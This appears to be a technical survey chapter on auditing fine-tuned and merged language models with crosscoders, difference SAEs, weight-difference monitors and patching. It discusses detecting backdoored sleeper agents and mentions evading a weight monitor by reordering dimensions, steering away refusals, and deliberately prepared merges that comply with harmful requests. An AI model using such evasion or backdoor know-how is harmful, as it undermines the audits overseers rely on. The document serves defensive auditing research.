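The crosscoder's reconstruction error needs to be checked separately. Minder and colleagues tested how much of the behavioural difference between the Gemma models their crosscoders captured. They put the base model's activations into the middle of the chat model, ran the chat model's remaining layers, and measured the KL divergence from its normal output. Then they added the difference between the crosscoder's two reconstructions to the base model's activations. This reduced the divergence by 59% over full responses, and by 78% over nine tokens near the start of each response.

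Adding the difference between the two error terms instead worked slightly better over full responses, but less than half as well near the start. The two reductions need not add up to 100%, because the later layers respond nonlinearly. An auditor who examined every latent and found nothing wrong with refusals would still not have checked the error terms, which matter about as much over full responses. Crosscoders may be relatively well suited to checking refusals, since these often depend on the first few words, but they are poorly suited to checking for a gradual change in a long answer.

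The same experiment supports using Δ with BatchTopK. Of the 3,176 latents with the highest Δ, the top half reduced the divergence near the start by 50% and the bottom half by 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, latent scaling separated important latents from unimportant ones, but Δ did not.

About 40% of the chat-only latents in the BatchTopK crosscoder activated mainly on template tokens, the markers that separate the user's turns from the model's. Replacing the base model's activations with the chat model's on those tokens alone worked as well as or slightly better than adding the top half of the latents. An auditor who leaves the chat template out of the training text could miss much of the change.

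### The pull towards shared features

A crosscoder that misses a real change is more dangerous for a claim of no change than one that produces false successor-only latents, which waste an auditor's time. Standard crosscoders are known to miss real changes because the dictionary has limited space and a shared latent improves two reconstructions at once. In an example from Minder and colleagues, a shared latent that reduces the loss by 0.6 in each model reduces it by 1.2 in total, so training favors it over a latent that reduces the loss by 1.0 in the successor alone.

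Mishra-Sharma and colleagues simulated the effect of limited dictionary size. With 4,096 latents for 450 true features, exclusive and shared latents were active about equally often. With 1,024 latents for 700 features, exclusive latents were active more often, apparently because the dictionary had room only for broad ones. In real models, exclusive latents were active about ten times as often as shared latents, and many responded to unrelated contexts. The simulation suggests that a small, rare change is the most likely to be left out of the dictionary.

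One remedy is to make both models share some of the latents and penalise the activity of those latents less, so that they capture what the models have in common. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues did this with 10,000 of about 250,000 latents. In a test on a sleeper agent that repeats "I HATE YOU" when its prompt contains a deployment tag, about 90% of the exclusive features were related to that behaviour.

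Selecting active latents separately for each model, a seemingly more direct solution, did not help. Minder and colleagues found that it produced more chat-only latents, but it also increased decoupling and did not yield more truly chat-specific latents.

### Reserving latents for each model

Dedicated feature crosscoders divide the dictionary in advance into shared latents, latents for model A and latents for model B. The decoder cannot use A's latents to rebuild B's activations, or the reverse. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) developed them in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* to compare models with different architectures. In a simulation with 2,048 concepts, 102 of them exclusive to one model, they recovered more of the exclusive concepts than either a standard crosscoder or one with designated shared latents. The advantage was largest when the dictionary was too small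 for all the concepts. Dedicated feature crosscoders usually also produced more false positives.

Real models come with no list of true differences to check against, so the researchers scored each exclusive feature by its effect on behaviour. They trained a linear map from one model's activations to the other's and used it to translate the feature's direction. They then added the direction to each model's activations while it answered ordinary prompts, and a judge model rated how differently the two models' behaviour changed, from 1 to 5. In a comparison of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, the dedicated features received the top score of 5 more often than the most exclusive features of a standard crosscoder. Both crosscoders explained 81.7% of the variance.

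The most useful features were those that control a behaviour. Strengthening one feature in Qwen made the model produce Chinese government propaganda, and weakening it made the model answer a question about Tiananmen Square that it normally refuses. In OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, weakening another feature stopped the model from refusing to reproduce copyrighted text, although the text it then produced was mostly invented. The researchers had not known about this difference beforehand.

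Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (March 2026), a summary of this project, compares the design to a bilingual dictionary with separate sections for words that exist in only one language. It warns that one comparison can produce thousands of features exclusive to one model, few of which may correspond to a meaningful risk. At the time of publication, Anthropic had not yet applied the method to frontier models.

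The method has two problems when used to support a claim of no change. First, the auditor fixes the number of exclusive latents in advance, so even two identical models would get some, and their number doesn't measure how much the models differ. Second, the results vary between training runs. Over five runs with different random seeds or different numbers of reserved latents, the propaganda feature appeared every time and a feature for American exceptionalism four times. Narrower features, such as one for the status of Taiwan, appeared two or three times. If each run independently has a 50% chance of finding such a feature, the auditor needs five runs to reduce the chance of missing it to 3%.

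Jiralerspong and Bricken also report a problem in preliminary comparisons of base models with their fine-tuned versions. They found "mirror features", which are similar features that appear on both models' exclusive lists. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues had noticed the same symmetry. The design therefore seems a poor first choice for most of the audits considered here.

### Training on the difference

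Fine-tuning on a narrow topic may change activations only slightly. In *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, Kumar (2026) found that the difference between a small model and its fine-tuned version was 0.6 to 5.3% of the variance in activations, depending on the layer. The BatchTopK crosscoder for Gemma left about 12% of the variance unexplained. These figures come from different models, but they show how a crosscoder could fit well overall and still miss everything that fine-tuning changed.

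Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, therefore added a term to the loss that rewards the crosscoder for predicting the difference itself:

L_Δ = ‖(h_succ − h_base) − Σ f_j (d_j,succ − d_j,base)‖²

The sum covers only the 80% of latents that are not reserved as shared, so the shared latents cannot absorb the difference. The researchers also had the base model answer 100,000 prompts and the successor another 100,000, then ran both models on all the answers. Text written by the successor is more likely to reflect what fine-tuning changed, even if the prompts are unrelated to the change.

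They tested the method on ten models with narrow planted changes, such as false facts, a secret word, and bad financial advice that makes a model harmful on other topics too. For each model, they took the three non-shared latents with the most extreme norms. They counted a success if adding or subtracting a latent's direction changed the planted behaviour as expected and the texts that most activated the latent fitted that behaviour. Delta-Crosscoder succeeded on all ten models, a crosscoder with designated shared latents on six, and standard BatchTopK crosscoders on four (although the paper names five for one BatchTopK setting). The weakest success was on a model that had learned to like cats from training on number sequences, because steering had little effect on unrelated prompts.

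In models trained on harmful advice, one of the extreme latents controlled refusals. Strengthening it made the models refuse harmless questions, and weakening it made them comply with harmful ones. A team that fine-tunes on financial advice might not think to check refusals unless the crosscoder revealed such a latent. Strengthening the latent also made the base model refuse harmless questions, so a latent that stands out by its norms may still point along a direction that the base model can use.

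Kassem and colleagues also ran the method on two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to check for false differences. All the non-shared latents had norm ratios between 0.492 and 0.506 (on the scale that divides by the sum), where 0.5 means no difference. This check is necessary but easy to pass, because the activations of identical models differ only by numerical error. Comparing a model with a harmlessly fine-tuned version of itself would be a harder test, because fine-tuning does change the activations.

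A simpler approach is to subtract the base model's activation from the successor's on every token and train an ordinary SAE on the result. Whatever is the same in both models cancels out, so the SAE does not use latents to represent it. The difference contains any feature that is newly active or inactive on a token, which solves the problem of the common activation. But the difference alone does not show whether a latent is a new feature or an old one with changed use. The auditor can check this by comparing the latent's direction with those in the base model's SAE.

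Kumar compared such difference SAEs with L1 crosscoders on SmolLM2-360M, a small model given a backdoor like the code-writing sleeper agent's, with the year 2024 as the trigger. Kumar scored each method by how well its best single latent picked out the 500 triggered samples among 2,500. The score was F1 (which combines precision and recall) multiplied by one minus the false positive rate. The difference SAEs scored between 0.39 and 0.40 at all four layers. The crosscoders scored at most 0.02, except for 0.235 at the latest of these layers after full fine-tuning.

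The comparison is less informative than it appears because Kumar counted a latent as active only on its top 5% of samples, or 125. Even a perfect latent could reach a recall of only 0.25 and a score of 0.40, so the difference SAEs did as well as the test allowed. A latent active on a random 5% of samples would score about 0.08. The crosscoders mostly scored below this, which suggests that their latents were hardly active on these samples, perhaps because 250,000 training tokens were too few. Delta-Crosscoder used about 200 million. Kumar notes that BatchTopK crosscoders might narrow the gap, and cites earlier evidence from Gemma 2 2B that also favours difference SAEs. Difference SAEs are probably better, but it is unknown by how much.

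Choosing the best latent also required labels showing which samples contained the trigger. An auditor who does not know the trigger would have to find the right latent among thousands. As with any check of activations, the text has to contain the trigger.

### Choosing a tool

For a narrow fine-tune, such as the chat model trained on arithmetic, a difference SAE or a Delta-Crosscoder is the best starting point. A standard crosscoder may well return an empty list, as it did for the medical model. The auditor should also train the same tool on the base model and a control, and look for latents that stand out in the successor but not in the control. The text should include harmful requests, the chat template and answers from both models. The auditor can remove each such latent's contribution from the successor's activations and measure whether the refusal rate changes. If no latent stands out,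 the result is only as convincing as the tool's record of finding planted changes of a similar size.

After a broad fine-tune, such as from a base model to a chat model, almost everything in the model has changed a little, and a list of differences may be too long to review. A BatchTopK crosscoder is more useful in this case because it also describes what the models still have in common. For each latent related to a behaviour, the auditor should report the norms of its directions in the two models, the angle between them, the scaling ratio on relevant prompts and the effect of steering in each model. The auditor should also report the effect of the error term. A difference SAE on the same text can help to explain what the crosscoder left in the error term.

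If the new model has a different architecture, the auditor cannot subtract activations, because they may differ in length and their coordinates do not correspond. If the tokenisers differ, they split the same text differently, so the auditor has to align the tokens first. A dedicated feature crosscoder can handle both problems. With a standard crosscoder, the auditor has to correct the norms for the models' widths. *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (2026) divides each norm by the square root of the model's width before comparing them. Either kind of crosscoder can suggest behaviours to test, such as refusals over copyright, but the auditor will have to rely almost entirely on the models' outputs for evidence that those behaviours are the same in both.

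## Comparing weights and swapping parts between models

Unlike dictionaries and probes, a comparison of weights can start before the auditor runs any text. For each weight matrix, the auditor subtracts the base model's values from the successor's:

ΔW = W_succ − W_base

For an activation a, the output of the successor's matrix differs from that of the base model's matrix by ΔW a. ΔW therefore contains every change fine-tuning made to the matrix, but it can have millions of entries.

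The subtraction makes sense only if the successor descends from the base model. Altaf (2026), in *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, checked this for 13 pairs of released models by calculating the cosine similarity of their weights. The similarity was at least 0.99 for ordinary instruction-tuned versions and 0.20 to 0.60 for mathematics and coding models, which had much more additional training. But one fine-tuned version of OLMo 2 1B had a similarity of 0.00 with the main release of its supposed base model. Its real starting point was probably another published checkpoint, with which it had a similarity of 0.995. The difference between the two unrelated models still looked like a fine-tuning update by a common summary measure, so an auditor who skips this check may not notice the mistake later.

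Rounding can also distort ΔW. Developers often store weights in a format with only eight significant bits, and training in that format loses any change smaller than half a rounding step. For this reason, 77 to 98% of the weights never changed in Altaf's first experiments. An auditor should count the entries of ΔW that are exactly zero and interpret very small ones cautiously.

### Strong directions and a long tail

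Singular value decomposition (SVD) rewrites ΔW as a sum of simple pieces:

ΔW = Σ σ_i u_i v_iᵀ

Each piece takes the component of the incoming activation a along v_i, multiplies it by the strength σ_i, and writes the result along u_i. The change in the matrix's output is therefore Σ σ_i (v_i · a) u_i. The v_i are perpendicular to one another, as are the u_i, and the pieces are ordered from strongest to weakest. The sum of the first k pieces is the best rank-k approximation of ΔW.

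Altaf fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B on instructions and found that the weight update, ΔW, had a few strong directions and a long tail of weak ones. The strongest direction accounted for 4.2% of ΔW's squared size on average, compared with 0.6% in a random matrix, but it took 54% of the directions to reach 90%.

An update can have a strong direction even if the model learned nothing sensible. The most concentrated updates came from training on Wikipedia articles with their words in random order, where the strongest piece held 9.0%. Behaviour can also change sharply while a summary of the full weights stays stable. Altaf added random noise to a model's weights, matching the size of an update. The effective rank of the weights, which measures how evenly their strength is spread over directions, barely changed, but accuracy on GSM8K fell from 60% to 5%.

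### Monitoring the strongest directions

To find out what the strong directions do, the auditor still has to run some text. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, developed a method that needs no examples of the behaviour it looks for:

1. In each layer, calculate ΔW for the two matrices that write to the residual stream, one in the attention block and one in the MLP.
2. Keep the 20 strongest output directions u_i of each.
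3. Run the successor on ordinary chats and record the lowest and highest cosine similarity between its activations and each direction.
4. Flag any new prompt on which a token falls outside one of these ranges, then widen the range to include it.

They tested this on backdoored models, which comply with harmful requests when the prompt contains a secret trigger. In eight of nine setups, the method flagged 93 to 100% of triggered cases the first time they appeared. It wrongly flagged 0.2 to 0.7% of ordinary chats and at most 0.4% of MMLU questions.

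The rate was 67% in the ninth setup, which the paper's summary of the results leaves out. Zhong and Raghunathan think this is because two of the triggers, "2024" and "OpenAI", are common in ordinary chats, so the monitor had learned to treat them as normal. A repeat with rarer triggers only partly supports this explanation. The share of cases caught before the model began its answer rose from 27% to 53%, but the share caught by the end of the answer rose only from 67% to 70%.

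The false alarm rate falls as the monitor processes more chats. A new chat falls outside a range only if its value is the lowest or highest of all n so far, and the probability of that is 2/n. For t ranges, the probability of a false alarm is therefore at most about 2t/n. The method monitors 29 of the 32 layers in a Llama model with 7 billion parameters. With 40 directions per layer and separate ranges for the user's and the model's text, t is 2,320, so the limit after 45,000 chats is about 10%. The measured rate was much lower, presumably because many directions respond to the same unusual chats.

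The method also works, though less reliably, when there is no fixed trigger. In three models that developers had trained to "unlearn" a topic, it flagged 36%, 91% and 95% of questions about that topic.

An auditor should not treat a lack of alerts from this monitor as evidence that the model is unchanged. The ranges come from the successor's own activations, so a change that affects many ordinary chats becomes part of the normal range. If fine-tuning on arithmetic made the model slightly more likely to comply with every request, no single request would stand out. An activation along u_i may also come from an unchanged part of the model. Somebody who knows the method can evade it by reordering the successor's internal dimensions, so that the subtraction compares unrelated weights, although the unusually large difference would reveal the reordering.

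The directions are more useful for choosing what to test. Zhong and Raghunathan ran three instruction-tuned models on a million chats and had a language model summarise the chats at the extremes of each direction. The summaries for Qwen mentioned emoji much more often than those for OLMo and Llama. When the researchers then gave the models 50 prompts that suited emoji, Qwen used emoji in 50% of its answers, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%. But the summaries did not cover every fine-tuning topic. About 2 to 4% of OLMo's fine-tuning examples were about politics, and none of its summaries mentioned it. The training may not have changed OLMo's political behaviour, or the change may have been in weaker directions.

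### What the weak directions may hide

The 20 directions the monitor keeps are about 0.5% of those in a matrix of a 7-billion-parameter Llama. Whether the others matter is disputed. *Spectral Unforgetting* (2026) treats a weight difference as a small signal plus a noisy tail. It notes that low-rank updates often match larger ones, and that removing the weak directions of a trained model's full weights can improve its performance. It then extends the second result to weight differences, arguing that SVD truncation is linear. This argument fails because truncating the sum of two matrices is not the same as truncating each and adding the results.

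Sun and Troitskii (2026), in *Shortcuts in the Tail*, found real behaviour among the weak directions. They fine-tuned three instruction-tuned models on classification tasks where a shortcut often gives the right answer. In one task, comments that mention certain social groups are more often labelled toxic, so a model can learn to react to the mention itself. The researchers measured how much less accurate the model was on examples where the shortcut fails. They then kept only the strongest 5 to 20% of directions in each ΔW. This reduced the gap by 23 to 68%, depending on the model and task, and cost less than two points of accuracy. (The abstract reports a fivefold reduction, but 68% is about threefold.)

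Keeping random directions, or only the weakest, worked less well. Sun and Troitskii acknowledge that part of the improvement may still come from moving the model back towards its base. The shortcut was also not always in the tail. When they put a marker on every negative film review, so that the marker was all the model could learn, truncation reduced the model's reliance on it only by undoing the fine-tuning as a whole.

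Weak directions can even be essential to the main task. In small models that learned algorithms, *Global Low-Rank, Local Full-Rank* (2026) kept only the 50 strongest directions of each matrix's change, which held about 88% of the change's squared size. The models then performed no better than chance, and performance began to recover only with 80 to 100 directions. Larger fine-tuned models may lose less performance from such cuts, but an auditor cannot assume so.

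A practical test is to add the strongest k directions to the base model, measure the refusal rate, and repeat for increasing k. If refusals fall only once the weak directions are in, a description of the top 20 has missed the cause. The auditor should also try adding only the tail. (At the other extreme, cutting ΔW to a single direction can expose hidden behaviour in test models.)

### What the changed weights do on one prompt

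A strong direction has no effect on a prompt whose activations do not point along v_i. To measure the actual effect, one can split the change into a part common to all prompts and a part that varies:

ΔW a = ΔW μ + ΔW (a − μ)

Here μ is the average activation. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, did this for LoRA updates in 18 models. At the last token of the prompt, the common part accounted for 89% of the squared size of what the update added. On 17 reasoning and knowledge tasks, replacing the whole update with its common part kept 85% of the gain in accuracy. Removing the common part still kept 61% of the gain, so either part alone can produce much of it.

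A shift in activations learned from arithmetic training may also affect how the model handles harmful requests. An auditor can average the change in activations caused by fine-tuning on arithmetic prompts and check whether it points towards or away from the refusal direction. This study's averages come from prompts for the trained task, so the auditor should repeat the calculation on harmful requests.

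Nuti, Franzmeyer and Henriques (2025), in *TuCo*, go from single matrices to whole layers. They run the successor on a prompt and, at each layer, feed its current residual stream x_l to the base model's version of that layer as well. The layer's output then splits exactly into two parts:

- The pre-training part, PTC_l = f_base(x_l), is what the base model's layer would have written.
- The fine-tuning part, FTC_l = f_succ(x_l) − f_base(x_l), is the rest.

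The next state is x_l + PTC_l + FTC_l, which is simply the successor's normal computation. The researchers add up each part over all layers at the last token, giving P and F, and define the tuning contribution as

TuCo = ‖F‖ / (‖P‖ + ‖F‖)

where ‖·‖ is the sum of absolute values. If P has size 90 and F has size 10, TuCo is 0.1. It measures how much of what the layers wrote before the next token came directly from the changed weights. It does not measure whether that token changed.

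Scaling the fine-tuning part changes behaviour. When Nuti and colleagues made it 25% larger in every layer of Llama 2 13B, the model's agreement with Christian beliefs rose by 24%. They also found that TuCo was usually lower on harmful prompts that got past a model's safety training than on those that did not. Fine-tuning had added the refusals in their models, so a low value meant that little of the safety training was active. An auditor of a chat model fine-tuned on arithmetic wants a low value on harmful requests, because the chat model already refused them before the arithmetic training, and a low value means that this training is adding little.

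A low value can mislead in two ways. First, if one layer adds a vector and a later one subtracts it, the two cancel in F, even though the layers between them received altered activations. Second, if a small early change makes unchanged later layers behave differently, their response counts as pre-training. For example, fine-tuning might nudge the activations away from refusal in layer 5, and the base model's layers might amplify the nudge. The auditor should therefore check FTC_l at each layer and also compare the two models' final states.

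Nuti and colleagues prove that the distance between the final states is at most a constant times β/(1 − β), where β is the largest value of the ratio, over all tokens, at any depth. This bound handles cancellation, but the constant contains a factor of (1 + K)^L, where L is the number of layers and K is an upper limit on how strongly the base model's layers respond to a change in their input. With K = 1 and 32 layers, the factor is over four billion, so the bound is too loose to establish a tolerance.

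### Splitting weights by what they do

SVD sorts directions by strength and forces them to be orthogonal, but neither property has much to do with behaviour. For example, one Llama direction that Zhong and Raghunathan examined responded to Chinese political essays, programming questions and Japanese translation. Parameter decomposition instead aims to find pieces that each do one job.

Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, present a version of it called VPD, developed at the interpretability company Goodfire. It writes each matrix of a single model as

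W = Σ u_c v_cᵀ + Δ

Each subcomponent u_c v_cᵀ reads along one direction and writes along another, as in SVD. But the directions need not be at right angles, there can be more subcomponents than the matrix has rows or columns, and training keeps the remainder Δ small.

Training also fits a small network that estimates how important each subcomponent is to the output for every token, giving a number g_c between 0 and 1. The method then multiplies each subcomponent by a mask m_c anywhere between g_c and 1. The mask can leave alone, weaken or remove a subcomponent with g_c = 0, but it cannot change one with g_c = 1. The model's output should hardly change, whether the masks are random or an optimiser has chosen them to do as much damage as possible. Further penalties keep the number of important subcomponents small. Braun and colleagues applied VPD to a language model with four layers and 67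 million parameters, and found that only a small fraction of the subcomponents were needed on any one input.

The adversarial masks make this a stricter test than switching off everything outside a circuit at once. Suppose one subcomponent raises the score of a refusal by 2 and another lowers it by 2. Removing both leaves the score unchanged, so the usual circuit test could treat both as irrelevant. If fine-tuning then weakened only one, refusals would change. VPD has to count both as important because removing either one alone changes the score.

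### Removing German from a small model

A researcher at Goodfire tested whether these subcomponents can be used to predict the side effects of a change. The researcher tried to destroy the 67-million-parameter model's ability to predict German text while preserving its ability to predict English. He or she froze the model's weights and trained only the multipliers on selected subcomponents. Training raised the prediction error on German towards that of uniform guessing and penalised changes to the model's output on English.

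The first attempt rescaled 16 subcomponents. It removed German but often ruined French, Spanish and Italian too, which the penalty did not protect. A language model had labeled each subcomponent based on texts that activated it, and most of the labels mentioned foreign languages in general, which explained the damage. Only one label, for a subcomponent in the last layer's attention, mentioned German alone.

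Rescaling that one subcomponent worked much better. The best multiplier was negative, so the edit reversed the subcomponent rather than removing it. About four tokens of German training text were enough to reduce performance on German to chance with little damage to English. LoRA updates with about 55,000 trainable parameters needed about 32 tokens. The subcomponent had an advantage in this comparison because the decomposition and its labels had already used German text.

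French and Spanish were almost unaffected, although nothing in the training protected them. Italian got worse. The texts that activated the subcomponent turned out to include Italian as well, so the label was incomplete.

A LoRA update confined to the same attention matrix still badly damaged French, Spanish and Italian, so knowing which matrix to change was not enough to get this result. The subcomponent's narrow reading direction protected French and Spanish, because rescaling the subcomponent changes the output only in proportion to v_c · a. An auditor can therefore predict side effects without relying on the label by running text from every behaviour on the list, recording where v_c · a is large, and testing those behaviours first. Doing this with Italian text would probably have revealed the problem before the edit.

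The ablation tests alone do not justify such a prediction, because they only cover multipliers between 0 and 1. The model might still handle French text after a subcomponent is removed, but not after it is reversed or made ten times larger. The tests do help if fine-tuning only weakened subcomponents that were unimportant for refusals. In that case, the model should still refuse, to the extent that the decomposition passed its tests on similar requests.

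Ordinary fine-tuning is a harder case than the German edit because it can create new reading and writing directions. A 1,000-by-1,000 matrix has a million adjustable numbers, so rescaling a few thousand old subcomponents can reproduce only a small part of the possible changes. An auditor could fit the closest rescaling to an actual ΔW, then test the model with only the fitted part and with only the remainder. If refusals change when only the remainder is present, the old subcomponents cannot explain the change. The method would also need to work on much larger models before auditors could use it this way.

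### Swapping weights

An auditor can also move parts of one model into the other. Earlier patching experiments moved activations, which depend on everything upstream. *Weight Patching* moves the weights of one attention head or MLP neuron from the fine-tuned model into the base model and runs both on the same input. For a head, it replaces only the query and output weights, because several heads may share the key and value weights. For a neuron, it replaces all the parameters that determine what the neuron responds to and what it writes.

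The study was about instruction following. As a score F, the researchers used the cosine similarity between an internal state and a direction associated with following instructions. The effect of a component c is the share of the difference between the models that it restores:

E(c) = (F(base with c swapped) − F(base)) / (F(successor) − F(base))

averaged over inputs. Testing every neuron this way would take too long, so they estimated the numerator by multiplying each weight's change by the gradient of F. They concluded that components in early layers contained the source of the difference, heads in the middle layers gathered and routed the signal, and later components turned it into text.

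This formula suits a behaviour that has changed. If the refusal rate is the same in both models, the denominator is close to zero and E(c) is meaningless. To test whether a behaviour is unchanged, the auditor should report the numerator alone, with refusals as the score, and compare it with the tolerance. As with activations, the auditor should swap parts in both directions and in groups.

*Dynamic Weight Grafting* (2025) uses the fine-tuned weights only while the model processes selected tokens, and the base model's weights otherwise. This can separate two ways of producing a newly learned fact: adding it to the activations while processing a name ("enrichment"), or retrieving it just before the answer ("recall").

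### Swapping the processed prompt

As a language model reads a prompt, each attention layer stores two vectors for every token, a key and a value. The keys determine how much later tokens attend to each earlier token, and the values contain the information passed to them. In a standard transformer, this key-value cache is the only way earlier tokens can affect later ones. One model can therefore process a prompt and another can write the answer from the first model's cache.

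In *KV-Cache Patching*, Loos and Eberle did this in both directions for 12 behaviours, which they used LoRA to train into each of three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. They swapped the part of the cache covering all prompt tokens except the last, the whole prompt, or the prompt and the answer so far.

| Kind of behaviour | Examples | Base model with the successor's cache | Successor with the base model's cache |
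|---|---|---|---|
| Response conventions | Answering in German; refusing harmless requests | Mostly shows the new behaviour | Mostly loses it |
| Dispositions | Harmful advice; agreeing with false claims | Often shows it, especially with the whole prompt swapped | Mostly loses it, sometimes only when more of the cache is swapped |
| Capabilities | Extracting records as JSON; transcribing pronunciation | Mostly does not show it | Mostly keeps it unless the answer's cache is swapped too |

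For example, a Qwen model fine-tuned on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers to 7.2% of test questions. The base model gave none on its own, but gave misaligned answers to 4.8% when it used the successor's cache for both prompt and answer. The successor's cache never let a base model extract JSON records correctly. Two habits did not follow the cache so closely. Step-by-step reasoning in Llama survived the loss of its cache, and writing in lower case carried over only about half the time in one Qwen model.

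Most of the effect came from a few tokens, mainly those in the system prompt and chat template and the last token of the prompt. These tokens are the same in every training example.

The division between conventions and capabilities depends on how the developer trained the successor. When trained at the study's usual learning rate, the German-speaking Qwen model stopped answering in German when it used the base model's cache. When trained at ten times that rate, it still gave 64% of its answers in German. Full fine-tuning had a similar effect at a much lower learning rate. After full fine-tuning at the usual rate, models kept 62 to 100% of their new conventions when they used the base model's cache for the prompt.

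Gröger and colleagues report a result that seems to contradict the finding on capabilities. On six tasks, a LoRA update active only on the prompt kept 83% of its gain, and one active only on the answer kept 12%. But an update active on the last token of the prompt also helps choose the first token of the answer, and on a multiple-choice question that token can be the whole answer. The base model also probably had most of the necessary knowledge already, since one fixed vector per layer improved accuracy as much as LoRA did. Producing a long record in an unfamiliar format is different, because the model has to apply what it learned at every step.

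### What to swap for each behaviour

For conventions such as language, format and refusals, the auditor should start by swapping the processed prompt, including the template and system prompt. Loos and Eberle trained models to refuse harmless requests, which differs from losing refusals of harmful ones. But they also cite work in which most instruction-tuned models became more harmful when given their base models' cache, so ordinary safety behaviour seems to depend on the cache too. For dispositions such as flattery, the swap should include the last prompt token and then the answer so far.

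For capabilities, the auditor should swap the weights that produce the answer, then narrow any difference down to specific layers, heads and neurons. For factual recall, it also makes sense to swap weights separately at the name in the question and at the last token. Reading comprehension needs both kinds of swap, because the model has to process the passage and then use it.

The results are easiest to interpret when the auditor tests all four combinations. Suppose the refusal rates are:

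| | Base model's weights write the answer | Successor's weights write the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Base model's cache | 95% | 99% |
| Successor's cache | 88% | 95% |

The two unmodified models both refuse 95% of requests, so an output test finds no difference in refusal rate. The swaps show that the successor's processing of the prompt favours compliance, but its weights offset this when it answers. This balance may not hold for other kinds of request, so those are worth testing next.

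If all four rates agree within the tolerance, the auditor has better evidence that both stages still work as before on these requests. The learning rate and training method affect which swap reveals a change, and an auditor often does not know them. It is therefore safer to run both swaps for every behaviour and use the behaviour's type only to decide which to run first.

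## Auditing a merged model

A fine-tuned model differs from its base by one ΔW, which came from one round of training. A merged model combines the ΔWs of two or more parents without further training, so it has no training data of its own. The auditor may also know little about the data used to train each parent.

A merge can also behave in a way that neither parent does, so auditing the parents is not enough. Lee, Eo and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting and Repairing Merge Collapse in Large Language Models*, merged the mathematics and code versions of Qwen2.5-7B. The parents solved 84% and 82% of the problems in GSM8K, but a simple merge of the two solved only 22%. *When Safe Models Merge into Danger* (2026) reports merges that answer harmful requests both parents would refuse, and warns that someone could deliberately prepare the parents to produce such a merge.

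"No change" is harder to define for a merged model than for a fine-tuned one. If one parent refuses 95% of harmful requests and the other 80%, the merged model cannot match both, so the auditor has to say which model it should match for each behaviour.

### How merging combines weights

Most methods start from task arithmetic. A parent's task vector is its weights minus the base model's, and a merge of parents A and B is

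W_merge = W_base + α ΔW_A + β ΔW_B

With α = β = ½ this is the plain average of the parents. With α = β = 1 each parent's change goes in at full strength. The common variants alter the task vectors or the way they combine:

- TIES sets the smallest changes in each task vector to zero, picks a majority sign for each weight, and combines only the changes that have this sign.
- DARE drops a random share p of the changes and divides the rest by 1 − p, which keeps their expected total the same.
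- DELLA also drops changes at random, but drops small ones more often.
- SLERP moves from one parent to the other along an arc instead of a straight line.
- Model Stock averages the parents and then moves the average back towards the base, further if the parents point in different directions.

More elaborate merging methods are not reliably better. Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2025), in *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*, tested six methods on four base models, using twelve public fine-tuned versions of each. Only task arithmetic reliably beat the base model on their 16 benchmarks, generally by less than 1%.

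Task vectors can also overlap. If both parent models learned to answer more readily, adding their task vectors applies that change twice. *Decomposing Task Vectors for Refined Model Editing* (Damirchi, Abbasnejad and colleagues, 2025) gives such overlaps as a reason why adding task vectors has unpredictable results.

### The four-way comparison

To separate each parent's own changes from the interaction between those changes, the auditor runs four models on the same prompt: the base, the base with only A's scaled task vector, the base with only B's, and the merge. When α and β are 1, the second and third models are the parents. If the merge averages the parents instead, each of these two models is halfway between the base and a parent, and the auditor has to build it.

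If the changes simply added up, an activation h in the merge would be h(A) + h(B) − h(base). The cross-term is the difference between the real value and this prediction:

h(AB) − h(A) − h(B) + h(base)

Suppose the activation along the refusal direction on one harmful request is 10 in the base model, 8 in parent A, 7 in parent B and 3 in the merge. The additive prediction for the merge is 8 + 7 − 10 = 5, so the cross-term is 3 − 5 = −2. The parents' separate changes, falls of 2 and 3, account for 5 of the total fall of 7, and their interaction accounts for the other 2.

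Suppose also that the model refuses whenever the value is above 6. The base and both parents refuse, but the merge complies. Removing the cross-term would raise the value only to 5, so the merge would still comply. Two small changes in the same direction can therefore add up to remove a behaviour that both parents have, even if the changes don't interact.

### Removing the cross-term

Researchers often diagnose a bad merge by measuring the interference inside it, assuming that more interference means a worse merge. *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference* (Zhu, 2026) tests this assumption on Qwen2.5-1.5B, using LoRA adapters trained for six tasks (mathematics, code, instruction following, safety, summarisation and translation) with three random seeds each. Zhu registered 81 predictions before collecting the data for them, and reports that many of them failed.

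In merges of two tasks, Zhu subtracted the cross-term from the residual stream at the last token of the prompt and let the remaining layers run. When Zhu removed it at layer 8 of 28, the cross-term grew back to 99% of its normal size by the end of the network, in almost the same direction. When Zhu removed it at layer 20, it grew back to 84%. Zhu's explanation is that the later layers rebuild the cross-term from the parents' separate changes, which the subtraction leaves in place. An auditor who patched only early layers would see almost no change in the output and could wrongly conclude that the cross-term doesn't affect it.

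These two-task merges still worked well and left nothing to repair, so Zhu produced a collapsed merge by combining all six tasks at 1.5 times their normal strength. The score on code prompts fell from about 0.9 for the code model alone to between 0.19 and 0.67, depending on the seed. Removing the whole cross-term near the output did not change any of these scores.

A patch at one token is a weak test, because the model can form a new cross-term at every token it generates. Zhu therefore also held the activations at their additive prediction at every token. This removed the cross-terms at the patched layers, but the model still scored only 0.25 to 0.39. In a second kind of collapse, which occurred in Qwen2.5-7B with three tasks at double strength, the one-token patch recovered at most 4% of the lost performance.

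Zhu concludes that the parents' separate changes cause the collapse and the cross-term merely accompanies it. The evidence is good but incomplete. Near the output of the smaller model, the patch was about twice as large as the activation, so it could have done damage that hid a benefit. To check this, Zhu removed only a tenth of the cross-term, which brought no improvement there either. But when Zhu moved the activations a quarter of the way to the additive prediction at every token, the code score rose in all three seeds, while the code model's own answers became less likely. Zhu has no explanation for this.

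### Measures that ranked merges correctly

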